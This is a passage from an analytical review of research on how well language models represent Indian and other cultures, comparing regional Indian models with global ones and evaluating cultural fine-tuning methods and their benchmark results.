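One experiment comes close to adding cultural text and nothing else. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, wanted more local content for models in 29 languages. They had a language model rate web pages for quality, subject and country of origin, and kept good pages whose country matched their language. They also generated multiple-choice questions on regional topics. Then they continued the pretraining of a 4-billion-parameter model for 10 billion tokens, with and without this material:

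| Test | Without cultural data | With cultural data |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (local exams in many languages) | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| IndoMMLU (Indonesia) | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| TurkishMMLU (Turkey) | 60.1 | 64.0 |

The gains are modest, and part of them may come from training on the test format, since the tests and some of the added data are multiple-choice questions. Jiang and colleagues did not report separate results for the web pages and the generated questions. The 29 languages include Bengali, Urdu and Nepali but not Hindi, and none of the three tests is specific to India.

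No published experiment appears to have added or removed text about Indian culture while keeping the rest of the training the same. *MAPLE* comes closest to removing such text, with models trained without Asian news, and the studies of Indic text come closest to adding it. Neither can show whether more writing from Assam would correct a model's stories about Assam.

A direct test could use fairly small models. *MAPLE*'s 1-billion-parameter models each took about five days to train on four graphics processors. Researchers could train two such models on the same web text, except that in one they would replace the pages about one Indian state with other pages of the same kind. They could then ask both models about that state and its neighbors. The questions would have to be easy enough for small models to answer, but the results would show whether the model trained without those pages simply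 lacks knowledge of the state or attributes neighboring states' customs to it.

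## Do models trained for India represent India better?

Several companies and research groups have built regional models for India, usually by adapting a foreign model. Some developers promise cultural awareness as well as fluent Hindi or Tamil. The developers of Nanda, a Hindi model, aim to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". Agarwal and colleagues tested whether such models are closer to Indian culture than general models.

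The researchers compared six regional models (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) with six global ones (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Gemma and Aya). The models have 7 to 24 billion parameters, except GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The researchers tested the models on cultural practices with questions from CulturalBench and etiquette scenes from NormAd. They tested them on values with the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ.

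The regional models did no better overall. They averaged about 60% on CulturalBench's questions about India, compared with 69% for the global models. On the Indian etiquette scenes, with only the country named, they averaged 39%, compared with 48% for the global models and 33% for guessing. Without GPT-4o, the global models still averaged 66% and 46%.

No model landed in India's quarter of the values map. With the standard prompt, every regional model was farther from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M came closest of the six, but Mistral 3.1, the model it was adapted from, was closer still.

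### Measuring a lean towards India or the United States

For the opinion questions, Agarwal and colleagues used the similarity measure from GlobalOpinionQA, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of answer shares. They subtracted a model's similarity to Americans from its similarity to Indians, and called the result the cultural alignment differential (CAD):

CAD = S(model, India) − S(model, US)

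A positive score means the model is closer to Indian opinion, and a negative score means it is closer to American opinion. The score can be large only if the two countries disagree, so the researchers also divided it by the distance between them:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − S(India, US))

This normalized score runs from −1 to +1, because the difference between a model's distances to the two countries can't exceed the distance between the countries.

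One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

With these rounded shares, Sarvam-M's similarity is about 0.23 to Indians and 0.59 to Americans, so its CAD is 0.23 − 0.59 = −0.36. The similarity between the two countries is about 0.48, so the distance between them is 0.52. Dividing the CAD by this distance gives an nCAD of −0.36/0.52, or about −0.7. Sarvam-M is far more certain than the public in either country, and it leans toward the American answer.

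Across all 94 questions, Sarvam-M's average nCAD was −0.22, a slightly stronger American lean than Mistral's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards American opinion. Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra were close to neutral, and no model leaned clearly towards India. Telling the models to answer as Indians or asking the questions in Hindi changed little. Sarvam-M also had almost no advantage in a writing experiment with Indian users.

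A neutral score can mean that a model has no consistent opinions. Suppose a model gave each answer to the question about military rule 20%, regardless of what the question asked. Its similarity would be about 0.86 to Indians and 0.54 to Americans, for an nCAD of about +0.6. It would look strongly Indian only because Indians are more evenly divided on this question than Americans. The researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options, so a model that always favored the first option would also get a nearly even spread. This may be why Airavata and Gajendra, which did little better than chance on the etiquette scenes, were among the models most similar to both populations.

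The paper claims that an American is a better proxy for Indian values than any of the regional models. This is true on the map but not on the opinion questions, where the average similarity between Americans and Indians was 0.48, while four regional models scored between 0.54 and 0.61 against Indian opinion. Evenly spread answers may partly explain the models' scores, but the scores still don't support the claim.

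### What the regional training changed

Comparing a regional model with its base model gives a better idea of what the extra training did. Each cell below shows the base model's result, then the regional model's. The etiquette scores are for scenes that name only the country.

| Base and regional model | CulturalBench, India | CulturalBench, US | Indian etiquette | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
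|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% | 36% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% | 36% → 36% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% | 48% → 38% | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% | 61% → 35% | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India, gaining three points, but it lost eight points on those about the United States. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* notes that Nanda's developers started from Llama 3, which the study did not include. Nanda scored 61% on the Indian questions, 12 points below the closely related Llama 3.1 8B (73%).

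The opinion results are more favorable to the regional models than the paper's discussion suggests. All four gave answers closer to Indian opinion than their base models did. But their answers also moved closer to American opinion, as would happen if the extra training mainly made the answers less one-sided.

Sarvam-M fell from 61% to 35% on Indian etiquette, the largest loss in the study. In one scene, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand at a friend's house in India. Many Indians would consider this disrespectful. Mistral correctly labeled it unacceptable, but Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable.

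Sarvam-M seems to have become worse at applying a rule or choosing among the three permitted answers, so lost knowledge of India probably doesn't fully explain its lower scores. When the prompt supplied the rule, so that the model had nothing to recall, Sarvam-M still scored below Mistral on both Indian scenes (64% against 78%) and American ones (77% against 88%).

Sarvam-M may also have become more likely to call behavior acceptable. If more of the Indian scenes than the American ones describe a breach of etiquette, this change would lower its Indian score and could raise its American one. Its American score did rise, from 56% to 60%, when only the country was named. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer, so this explanation is a guess.

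### How strong is the evidence?

The tests include only 46 CulturalBench questions and 29 etiquette scenes about India. The researchers asked each one many times, which makes a model's score on those questions more precise but does not show how the model would do on other questions about India.

Sarvam-M's two-point loss on CulturalBench amounts to about one question, and Aryabhatta's gain to slightly more than one. The paper marks both as statistically significant, which is possible only if each repetition counts as a separate observation. Gajendra's loss amounts to nearly six questions, and Sarvam-M's loss on etiquette to seven or eight scenes, so these two larger losses are less likely to be due to chance in which questions the tests included.

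Comparisons between Indian and American questions are even weaker evidence. Every model did better on CulturalBench's American questions, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models know more about American culture. But there are only 20 American questions, and they may be easier, since GPT-4o got 98% of them right. Comparing two models on the same Indian questions avoids the problem of unequal difficulty.

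The choice of base model matters too. Developers often start from a version without fine-tuning, but the researchers compared each regional model with a version that the original company had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They argue that this is fair because such fine-tuning adds no new facts, but it can still change a test score. In Takase and Honda's Japanese comparison, the fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored almost nine points lower than the original on a quiz about Japan. The losses in the table could therefore partly reflect a difference in quality between, for example, Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 2 and a small project's fine-tuning of Gajendra. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between the two finished models.

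The models were also small and are now old. Agarwal and colleagues defend testing them as prototypes for larger national models, but the results can't show how those larger models will perform.

A government test appears to contradict the study, but each model answered only five questions. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave Sarvam-M 60% for "Indian cultural knowledge" and four general models between 10% and 30%. The ministry concludes that models need specific Indian fine-tuning in addition to ordinary pretraining. The difference between the best and worst models could easily be chance (p = 0.22), and the ministry itself calls the results indicative.

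The test covered the constitution, national history, public health, farm price supports and state government. A model could do well on these topics without knowing local customs, such as what people in Assam eat for breakfast. The test also left out Mistral 3.1, the model Sarvam AI started from, so it can't show what Sarvam AI's training added.

### Why did adaptation work better in Japan?

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. They read the regional models' technical reports and found that nearly all the models relied on instruction data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the base model's pretraining data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indic languages. They added only a small amount of text originally written in Hindi, such as 6,000 wikiHow articles. Like translated pretraining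 text, translated instructions can improve a model's Hindi without adding knowledge of India.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on text by Indians. Two of their examples also complicate it. Aya's developers used a large multilingual collection, and Krutrim-2 appears to have had its own pretraining in India, yet both models leaned towards American opinion.

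The amount of training text probably explains much of the contrast with Japan. Swallow improved greatly on the quiz after training on 210 billion additional Japanese tokens, while the models given 20 billion or fewer improved little or not at all. Most of the changes Agarwal and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning, which uses far less text than continued pretraining. Given this evidence, it is not surprising that a small amount of Hindi text didn't add cultural knowledge.

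Nanda did have continued pretraining, so the stage of training can't be the only reason. The origin of the text may also matter. Japanese is one of the most common languages on the web, so developers can collect a lot of text that Japanese people wrote for each other, while Indian developers have much less. When NVIDIA adapted its own model to Indic languages in October 2026, it used much more translated text than natural text because, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), natural text is scarce in many of those languages.

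The tests also differed in language. The Japanese quiz was in Japanese, so a model could gain by reading Japanese better. The CulturalBench scores in the table come from questions in English, on which better Hindi is no help. Agarwal and colleagues also asked the questions in Hindi, and there two of the regional models clearly beat their base models:

| Base and regional model | Questions about India, in Hindi | Questions about the US, in Hindi |
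|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 27% → 39% | 32% → 48% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 40% → 49% | 53% → 65% |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 27% → 29% | 32% → 31% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 58% → 55% | 70% → 75% |

Airavata and Aryabhatta gained even more on the questions about the United States than on those about India. Their training evidently improved their Hindi, but there is no sign that it taught them more about India. Some of Swallow's gain could likewise come from better Japanese. The Basque study ruled out better language skills as the explanation by asking its questions in English, but nobody appears to have run the same check on Swallow.

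### Indian models trained from scratch

A developer that trains a model from scratch can choose all of its training text. BharatGen, a government-supported project at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, did this for PARAM-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) argue that India needs models designed for it from the start, because fine-tuning comes too late to make up for pretraining data with hardly any Indian text.

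PARAM-1 trained only on English and Hindi. The first phase used 3.48 trillion tokens of English and 1.52 trillion of Hindi, and two later phases split their text evenly between the languages. The developers then tested it on SANSKRITI, the large multiple-choice test of Indian culture, against other small models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | SANSKRITI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 69.8 |
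| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 69.7 |
| Granite 3.1 | 2 | 61.0 |
| PARAM-1 | 2.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 55.5 |
| Sarvam-1 | 2 | 52.6 |

In Pundalik and colleagues' own table, two general models beat PARAM-1 by almost ten points on Indian and cultural tasks, so the table does not support their description of its results as state of the art among open models. Sarvam-1, the other model made for India, came last. Most of the models compared had no later fine-tuning, so the comparison largely avoids the problem with the base models in the earlier study.

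SANSKRITI gives an advantage to models with plenty of English training, because its questions are in English and mostly cover topics that are well documented online. PARAM-1 might do better on Hindi questions about daily life. Still, PARAM-1's developers chose SANSKRITI as their cultural test, and pretraining on roughly 30% or more Hindi was not enough for the model to do well on it.

A shortage of training data can't explain PARAM-1's weaker results compared with Sarashina 2.2 3B, the Japanese model that beat one ten times its size on the quiz about Japan. The two models are about the same size, and PARAM-1 trained on about 2.8 trillion tokens of Hindi, while Sarashina trained on 2.3 trillion of Japanese.

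The origin of PARAM-1's Hindi tokens might explain the contrast. The largest Hindi corpus described earlier has about 90 billion tokens, and PARAM-1 used about 17 times as many in its first phase alone. Its developers list scanned books, translations from a government-funded project and AI4Bharat's Sangraha corpus as sources, but don't say how much came from each. Unless the collection of scanned books was enormous, much of the Hindi must have been translated or repeated. The two tests were in different languages, which could also explain part of the contrast.

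The most ambitious Indian models are Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam AI launched on February 18, 2026. In Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, says the company built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency". But according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company took some of its fine-tuning prompts from open datasets. It trained the models in India, on 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively, and generated synthetic text for every category of pretraining data. It devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but gives no figure for how much of that text Indians wrote.

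Sarvam AI reports that the larger model won about 90% of comparisons on the company's own test of Indian languages. The company wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into 22 languages. Sixty of the prompts are about science, mathematics or programming, and the rest are general chat. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. The results are good evidence that the model writes Indian languages well, but they are almost no evidence about culture, since the answer to a translated programming question doesn't depend on where it is asked.

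Sarvam AI's announcement includes no cultural test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists two further Indian tests for the 30B model: MILU, which is only partly about India, and IndicParam, which tests understanding of low-resource Indic languages. It lists no further Indian tests for the 105B model. It does list a "Sanskriti" result for PARAM-2, BharatGen's larger successor model, but notes that this is a test of multilingual ability, not the cultural test of the same name. Ten of the 12 organizations that the Indian government supports to build such models had published no scores in any of the areas the paper surveyed.

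Both Sarvam models are free to download, so outside researchers could easily fill these gaps by running the models on the questions that Agarwal and colleagues used.

### Does the developer's location matter?

Governments often assume that a model built in their own region will represent it better. In *Computational Orientalism*, Shahid (2026) tested this assumption for the Middle East by comparing GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi trained partly on Arabic text. Each model had 140 conversations in English about the region. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the answers from 0 to 3 on seven patterns that the literary critic Edward Said identified in Western writing about the East, such as treating the region as uniform or its people as passive.

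Falcon scored 2.18 and GPT-4 scored 1.73, on a scale where higher is worse. Falcon did worse in 104 of the 140 pairs of conversations, but not on every question. When asked how citizens take part in political debate, GPT-4 described Middle Eastern politics mainly in terms of restrictions, while Falcon presented people there as acting strategically within those restrictions.

Shahid acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of where a model was built from the effect of its size. Falcon has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models like GPT-4, and small models tend to write in cruder generalizations. A fair test would compare Falcon with an American or European model of the same size. The scores also come from a single AI judge whose reliability wasn't formally checked against human judges, and the conversations didn't test Falcon's Arabic.

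Shahid puts more trust in a pattern both models shared. Each scored about 2.5 for treating Western ways of analyzing politics as neutral and universal, which Shahid attributes to the Western text in their training data. But a strict scoring guide could also have produced both high scores. Scoring English essays by Middle Eastern scholars the same way would help show whether it did.

Shahid argues that a developer's location matters only when its model's training data is largely insulated from Western text. As evidence, Shahid cites a study in which GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, each reflected the dominant norms of its developer's country. If so, an Indian developer that relies on English web pages and translations of them would have little advantage over an American one.

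The Indian results fit this reading, and model size can't explain some of them. Sarvam-M and Mistral 3.1 have the same number of parameters, and PARAM-1 is slightly larger than the Gemma model that beat it. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the developer's location either, because the developers also differed in their budgets, methods and data. Sarashina's results suggest that a local developer can do much better when it has enough local text.

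A developer in India may still find it easier to obtain such text, for example by scanning regional books or paying people in small towns to write. But a model can be called Indian even if its developer did not do this. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* counts a model as fully indigenous if an Indian organization trained it from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a "significant share" of Indian data. It sets no minimum share, and developers rarely publish enough information to calculate theirs.

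## What does fine-tuning on cultural data improve, and what does it cost?

Developers of Indian regional models mostly fine-tuned them on general instructions translated from English. Several research groups have instead fine-tuned models on small sets of examples chosen for their cultural content. This takes few resources and usually raises the score on at least one test. How much the higher score means depends on the test. One team tested its models on the same questions it had trained them on, with answers from different people. Others used tasks almost unrelated to the training examples.

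### Survey answers as training examples

The best-known early method is *CultureLLM*. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) built its training data from 50 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, migration and politics. They defined nine cultures by language and treated each culture's average answer as the correct one. Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so they used GPT-4 to help produce ten rewordings of each question and a program to discard those whose meaning had changed. With these 500 extra examples, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for one culture cost about $6.

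Rewording a survey question adds no new opinions. The model for Arabic culture still learns only 50 answers, each an average for Iraq and Jordan. The check on meaning also accepted some odd rewordings, including one that changed a statement about wanting to make one's parents proud into one about bringing "vanity" to them.

The main test was very different from the training data. The models had to decide whether each of about 68,600 texts in the nine languages was offensive, hateful, threatening, biased or spam. The culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4.

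It is unclear why training on opinions about religion and politics helps a model recognize spam, but part of the reason may be that the model answers more decisively. GPT-3.5 often gave a balanced discussion or replied that it could not judge without context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear verdict. On a test that accepts only "offensive" or "not offensive", giving clear verdicts can raise a model's score even if its picture of the culture has not improved.

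Li and colleagues also ran a small test of open-ended answers, using 65 questions written by GPT-4. Google's Gemini Pro judged the fine-tuned model better for eight of the nine cultures. This test was closer to the training data, since its questions covered the same seven survey topics, and the judge was another language model.

### Adding narratives to surveys

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, studied where such gains come from. They used the same kinds of survey data and test for ten cultures, with three newer and smaller models. For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original weights.

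Survey training made the models much better at answering in the required form. Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable answers to 21% of the test questions before the training and 11% after it, while Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 12% to zero. But Llama's score on offensive language did not improve. The training evidently helped it follow the instructions without helping it recognize what offends people in each culture.

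The researchers then added two kinds of descriptive text: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and the etiquette scenes and norms from NormAd. The table shows each model's average F1 score, which combines how many of the offensive texts a model finds with how often it is right when it flags one:

| Model | Survey only | Survey and Wikipedia | Survey and NormAd | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
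| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 31.2 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.2 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 44.1 |

Only Llama gained much. It scored 38.4 after training on NormAd alone, so NormAd's scenes account for most of its improvement. The test texts did not come from NormAd, but judging whether a post is offensive is more like judging whether Sarah was rude to her host than like rating the importance of family. Llama may therefore have benefited from practice at a similar task as much as from knowledge of etiquette.

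Adilazuarda and colleagues put more weight on a second result, that narratives make the adapters more distinct from one another. They tested every adapter on every culture and calculated:

distinctiveness = (1/n) Σ (score of culture *i*'s own adapter on culture *i* / best score of any adapter on culture *i*)

If the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the best-scoring adapter, the Turkish one, scores 45, Korea contributes 36/45, or 0.8, to the average. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised the average from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama and by 0.02 for each of the other two models. Adding both NormAd and Wikipedia left Llama's average at 0.76 and lowered the other two models' averages, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

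The measure is also flawed because ten identical adapters would tie on every test, making each ratio 1. Qwen's high scores (0.86 to 0.94) could therefore mean that its adapters hardly differ.

Some of the apparent harms of fine-tuning are misleading too. After training on NormAd alone, Gemma scored 8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where even a model that had forgotten everything could get about 25% by guessing. Adilazuarda and colleagues think Gemma had probably become worse at following instructions. When they combined NormAd with survey data, Gemma scored 55%, ten points more than with survey data alone.

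In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had models play people from a given culture in everyday social situations, fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations, and tested them on the World Values Survey. Several models moved closer to the survey answers. They had trained on conversations, so the improvement can't come from practice with the test format. But because language models generated those conversations, the training may have made models more likely to use what they already associated with a culture, including any clichés.

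### Closer to the average, less varied

Fine-tuning a model on survey answers can bring it closer to a population and still misrepresent that population, because people within a country disagree. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured both effects in *Aligned but Flattened*. They asked six models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, to answer 31 survey questions as real respondents from 14 countries would. They described each respondent to the models, including the person's country, region, age, sex, education and social class. They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning on the answers of 20 people per country.

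The test was about as close to the training data as it could be without repeating it, with the same questions and countries but different respondents. Both of the study's measures use the similarity between two answers. For questions with unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For questions with a scale, a near miss earns partial credit:

similarity = 1 − (steps between the two answers / (number of options − 1))

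On a four-point scale, answers one step apart have a similarity of 2/3. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. *Diversity* is the average difference (1 minus similarity) between the model's answers for two people from different countries.

Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity collapsed:

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Different answers per question, before | Different answers per question, after |
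|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | | 3.6 | |

After fine-tuning, Gemma gave almost the same answer to each question whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander. Five of the six models also chose the most common human answer more often than people do (52% to 58% of the time, compared with 50%).

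Giving less varied answers can raise a model's alignment score. Suppose 60% of people in every country would answer yes, and nothing in their descriptions indicates who. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them and has a diversity of zero. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of people reproduces the real split but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training a model to predict individuals therefore pushes it towards the majority answer when the descriptions reveal little about a person's views.

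The researchers also recorded only each model's most likely answer, which can hide variety. Sampling answers according to the model's own probabilities would show how much variety remained. These two points probably don't explain the whole collapse, since a person's country helps predict some answers and Gemma hardly used it.

On questions with a scale, the models sometimes settled on an answer that wasn't the most common. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this option is safe because it is near most people's answers. That explanation is incomplete, because under their own scoring "trust somewhat" would have been closer to the respondents' answers on average.

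The researchers also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, citing the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. Qwen 2.5's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But after training on answers from all 14 countries, three of the six models matched the group better. All six got worse only when the researchers left out the American and Australian answers.

The paper's proposed internal cause is that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior only within a narrow part of its internal representation. The model would then keep the strongest signal, the majority view, and lose finer distinctions. To look for this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. The newly active neurons usually numbered less than half the original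 set.

This fits the hypothesis, but the causation could also run the other way. A model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons. Zhang, Xu and Zhang state that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test.

India was not among the 14 countries, and the study did not look at open writing. But everyday customs often differ between India's regions, so a model trained on an Indian average would risk giving one answer where Indians have several.

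### One model for several cultures

Most companies would rather run one model for everyone than a separate model for each culture. Li and colleagues found that a single CultureLLM trained on all nine cultures beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%, about half the gain of the separate models. A likely reason is that the cultures' training data interfere with each other, since the same survey question has a different correct answer for each culture and only a short instruction indicates which one to give.

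Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on one culture at a time and on five together, then tested it on offensive language, spam, stereotypes and similar tasks. The figures are average F1 scores:

| Culture | Survey answers, one culture | Survey answers, all five | With reworded questions, one culture | With reworded questions, all five |
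|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Bengali | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Chinese | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Turkish | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |

Combining cultures lowered four of the five scores with the plain survey answers but raised three with CultureLLM's reworded questions. These results are mixed, though the paper treats them as confirmation of interference. They are also noisy. The combined model's score on Arabic hate speech had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs.

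The team's own method, CultureManager, avoids the conflict by keeping cultures apart. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, such as how Spanish speakers express disapproval on social media.
2. A search program finds web pages and summarizes them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into about 1,000 practice examples per culture, in the format of the test.
4. The model trains a separate adapter for each culture. When a new text arrives, the model first decides which culture it belongs to and then uses that adapter.

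CultureManager had the highest average for four of the five cultures, and the model chose the right culture for over 95% of texts on most tasks. However, the researchers designed the training data to closely resemble the tests, and they gave GPT-4o sample inputs from each test, without the answers. The results show that practice on a task helps with that task, but not whether it helps with others, such as describing a Turkish wedding.

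No human checked the generated examples, and some are clichés. One is the statement, labelled true, that German companies follow rules strictly and treat them as central to working life. A model trained on such examples could do better on a quiz while writing more stereotyped stories.

Targeted training also seems to be most useful where a model is weak. With the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager raised the Arabic average by only 2.5 points, from 65.1 to 67.6, while the two survey-based methods lowered it. In Bengali, CultureManager raised the same model's score from 33.0 to 50.7. This comparison covers only two languages.

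### Cultural examples or cultural labels?

Developers could also select cultural examples from the instruction data they already have. Sahu and colleagues, whose audit found little cultural content in such data, tried two ways of using their labels. Both experiments used versions of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a dataset made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

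In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the finished model further on only the examples with cultural content, about 475,000 of 3.1 million. In the second, they started from the version without fine-tuning and trained it on all 3.1 million examples, with labels attached. Each label gave one fact about an example, such as its subject, task, type of cultural content or place. For a question about what gift to take to a wedding in Egypt, the labels would include "social norms" and "Egypt".

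The labels appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers removed all the labels from half of the prompts and dropped about half of each example's labels at random. The model therefore had to learn to write the labels itself before answering, as it must when a user asks an ordinary question.

The table shows the change in accuracy. The first experiment's baseline is the finished model, and the second's is a model trained on the same data without labels:

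| Test | Only cultural examples | All examples, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |

The first experiment improved neither cultural test and made the model worse at mathematics. The "cultural" examples were probably a poor source of cultural knowledge. They contained only about 7,000 different prompts, each translated into dozens of languages. Many may also have been translation tasks, since the labeling model marked 95% of such tasks across the team's main datasets as cultural.

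The mathematics score may have fallen because the selected examples contained so little mathematics that the model forgot some of it, or because the new dataset was worse than the one the finished model had learned from. The finished model fell to 55.1, the same score as the model trained on the full dataset, which included mathematics. Fine-tuning the finished model on 475,000 random examples would have distinguished between the two explanations.

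Mixing general examples into the fine-tuning data may prevent such losses. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, and their model, which handles both images and text, improved on cultural tests without getting worse at general tasks.

Labels did better, but their eight-point gain holds only when the model answers NormAd's questions immediately. When the model reasoned step by step first, labels lowered its score from 68.6% to 64.7%. Labels lowered scores in all four comparisons that allowed reasoning. For South Asian scenes in English, the loss was almost 11 points. Writing "social norms, India" before an answer may work as a very short form of reasoning, which adds nothing once the model reasons at length.

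That would also help explain why performance improved on norms but not on facts, though Sahu and colleagues did not test this. Labels add no information about any culture. They can signal that the country matters, which helps if the model has already learned the rule about eating with the left hand and only has to apply it, but not if it never learned what children in Assam eat as a snack. On BLEnD's questions about Assam, the model without labels got 7% right in Assamese and 27% in English, and labels changed neither figure by much more than a percentage point.

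The general training examples did not resemble NormAd or BLEnD, the two cultural tests, but the instructions for the labeling model used scenes from NormAd to illustrate social norms and questions from the stereotype test to illustrate bias. Labels raised the scores on both of those tests but not on BLEnD, which had supplied no examples. The labels may fit the first two tests unusually well, though this does not mean that the model saw the answers. A different test of etiquette would show whether the gain is general. Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of about a point could be chance.

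### Fine-tuning on Indian data

The survey experiments offer little direct evidence about India. *From Surveys to Narratives* uses Bangladesh to represent Bengali culture, although the Indian state of West Bengal also has tens of millions of Bengali speakers. Work on Indian languages has focused more on building datasets. In a workshop abstract, Tangarajan and Sharma mention the South Asian Instruction Dataset and Pragyaan, which combines human selection with automatically generated examples in several Indian languages.

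Tangarajan and Sharma propose involving native speakers, teachers and linguists throughout, to check translations, write prompts about their own culture and correct biases carried over from English. Further training would use India-specific preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. Tangarajan and Sharma report marked improvements in cultural accuracy in several low-resource Indian languages, and better results from mixing English with local examples than from local examples alone. The abstract gives no scores and does not describe the tests, so it is unclear how large the improvements were or how closely the tests resembled the training data.

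Preference data could help correct the errors that Indian readers find in stories, because many of these errors are hard to write down as facts. A resident of Amritsar may never think to state which dishes don't belong in the same meal, but would notice which of two stories described the dinner correctly. If readers also corrected the passages they marked in *TALES*, each passage and its correction would form a training pair. Researchers could then test the model on stories about towns and occasions that the pairs did not cover.

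They would also have to record where each reader lives. If they pooled everyone's choices, a model could learn the majority's customs as if all Indians shared them.

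## Do models know more about a culture than they show?

According to most of the explanations so far, a model describes a place poorly because it has read too little about it. But the model may also have learned the facts and not use them when it writes. A model that lacks the facts needs new training text, while one that has them might improve with better instructions or with practice at using what it has already learned.

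### Questions made from story errors

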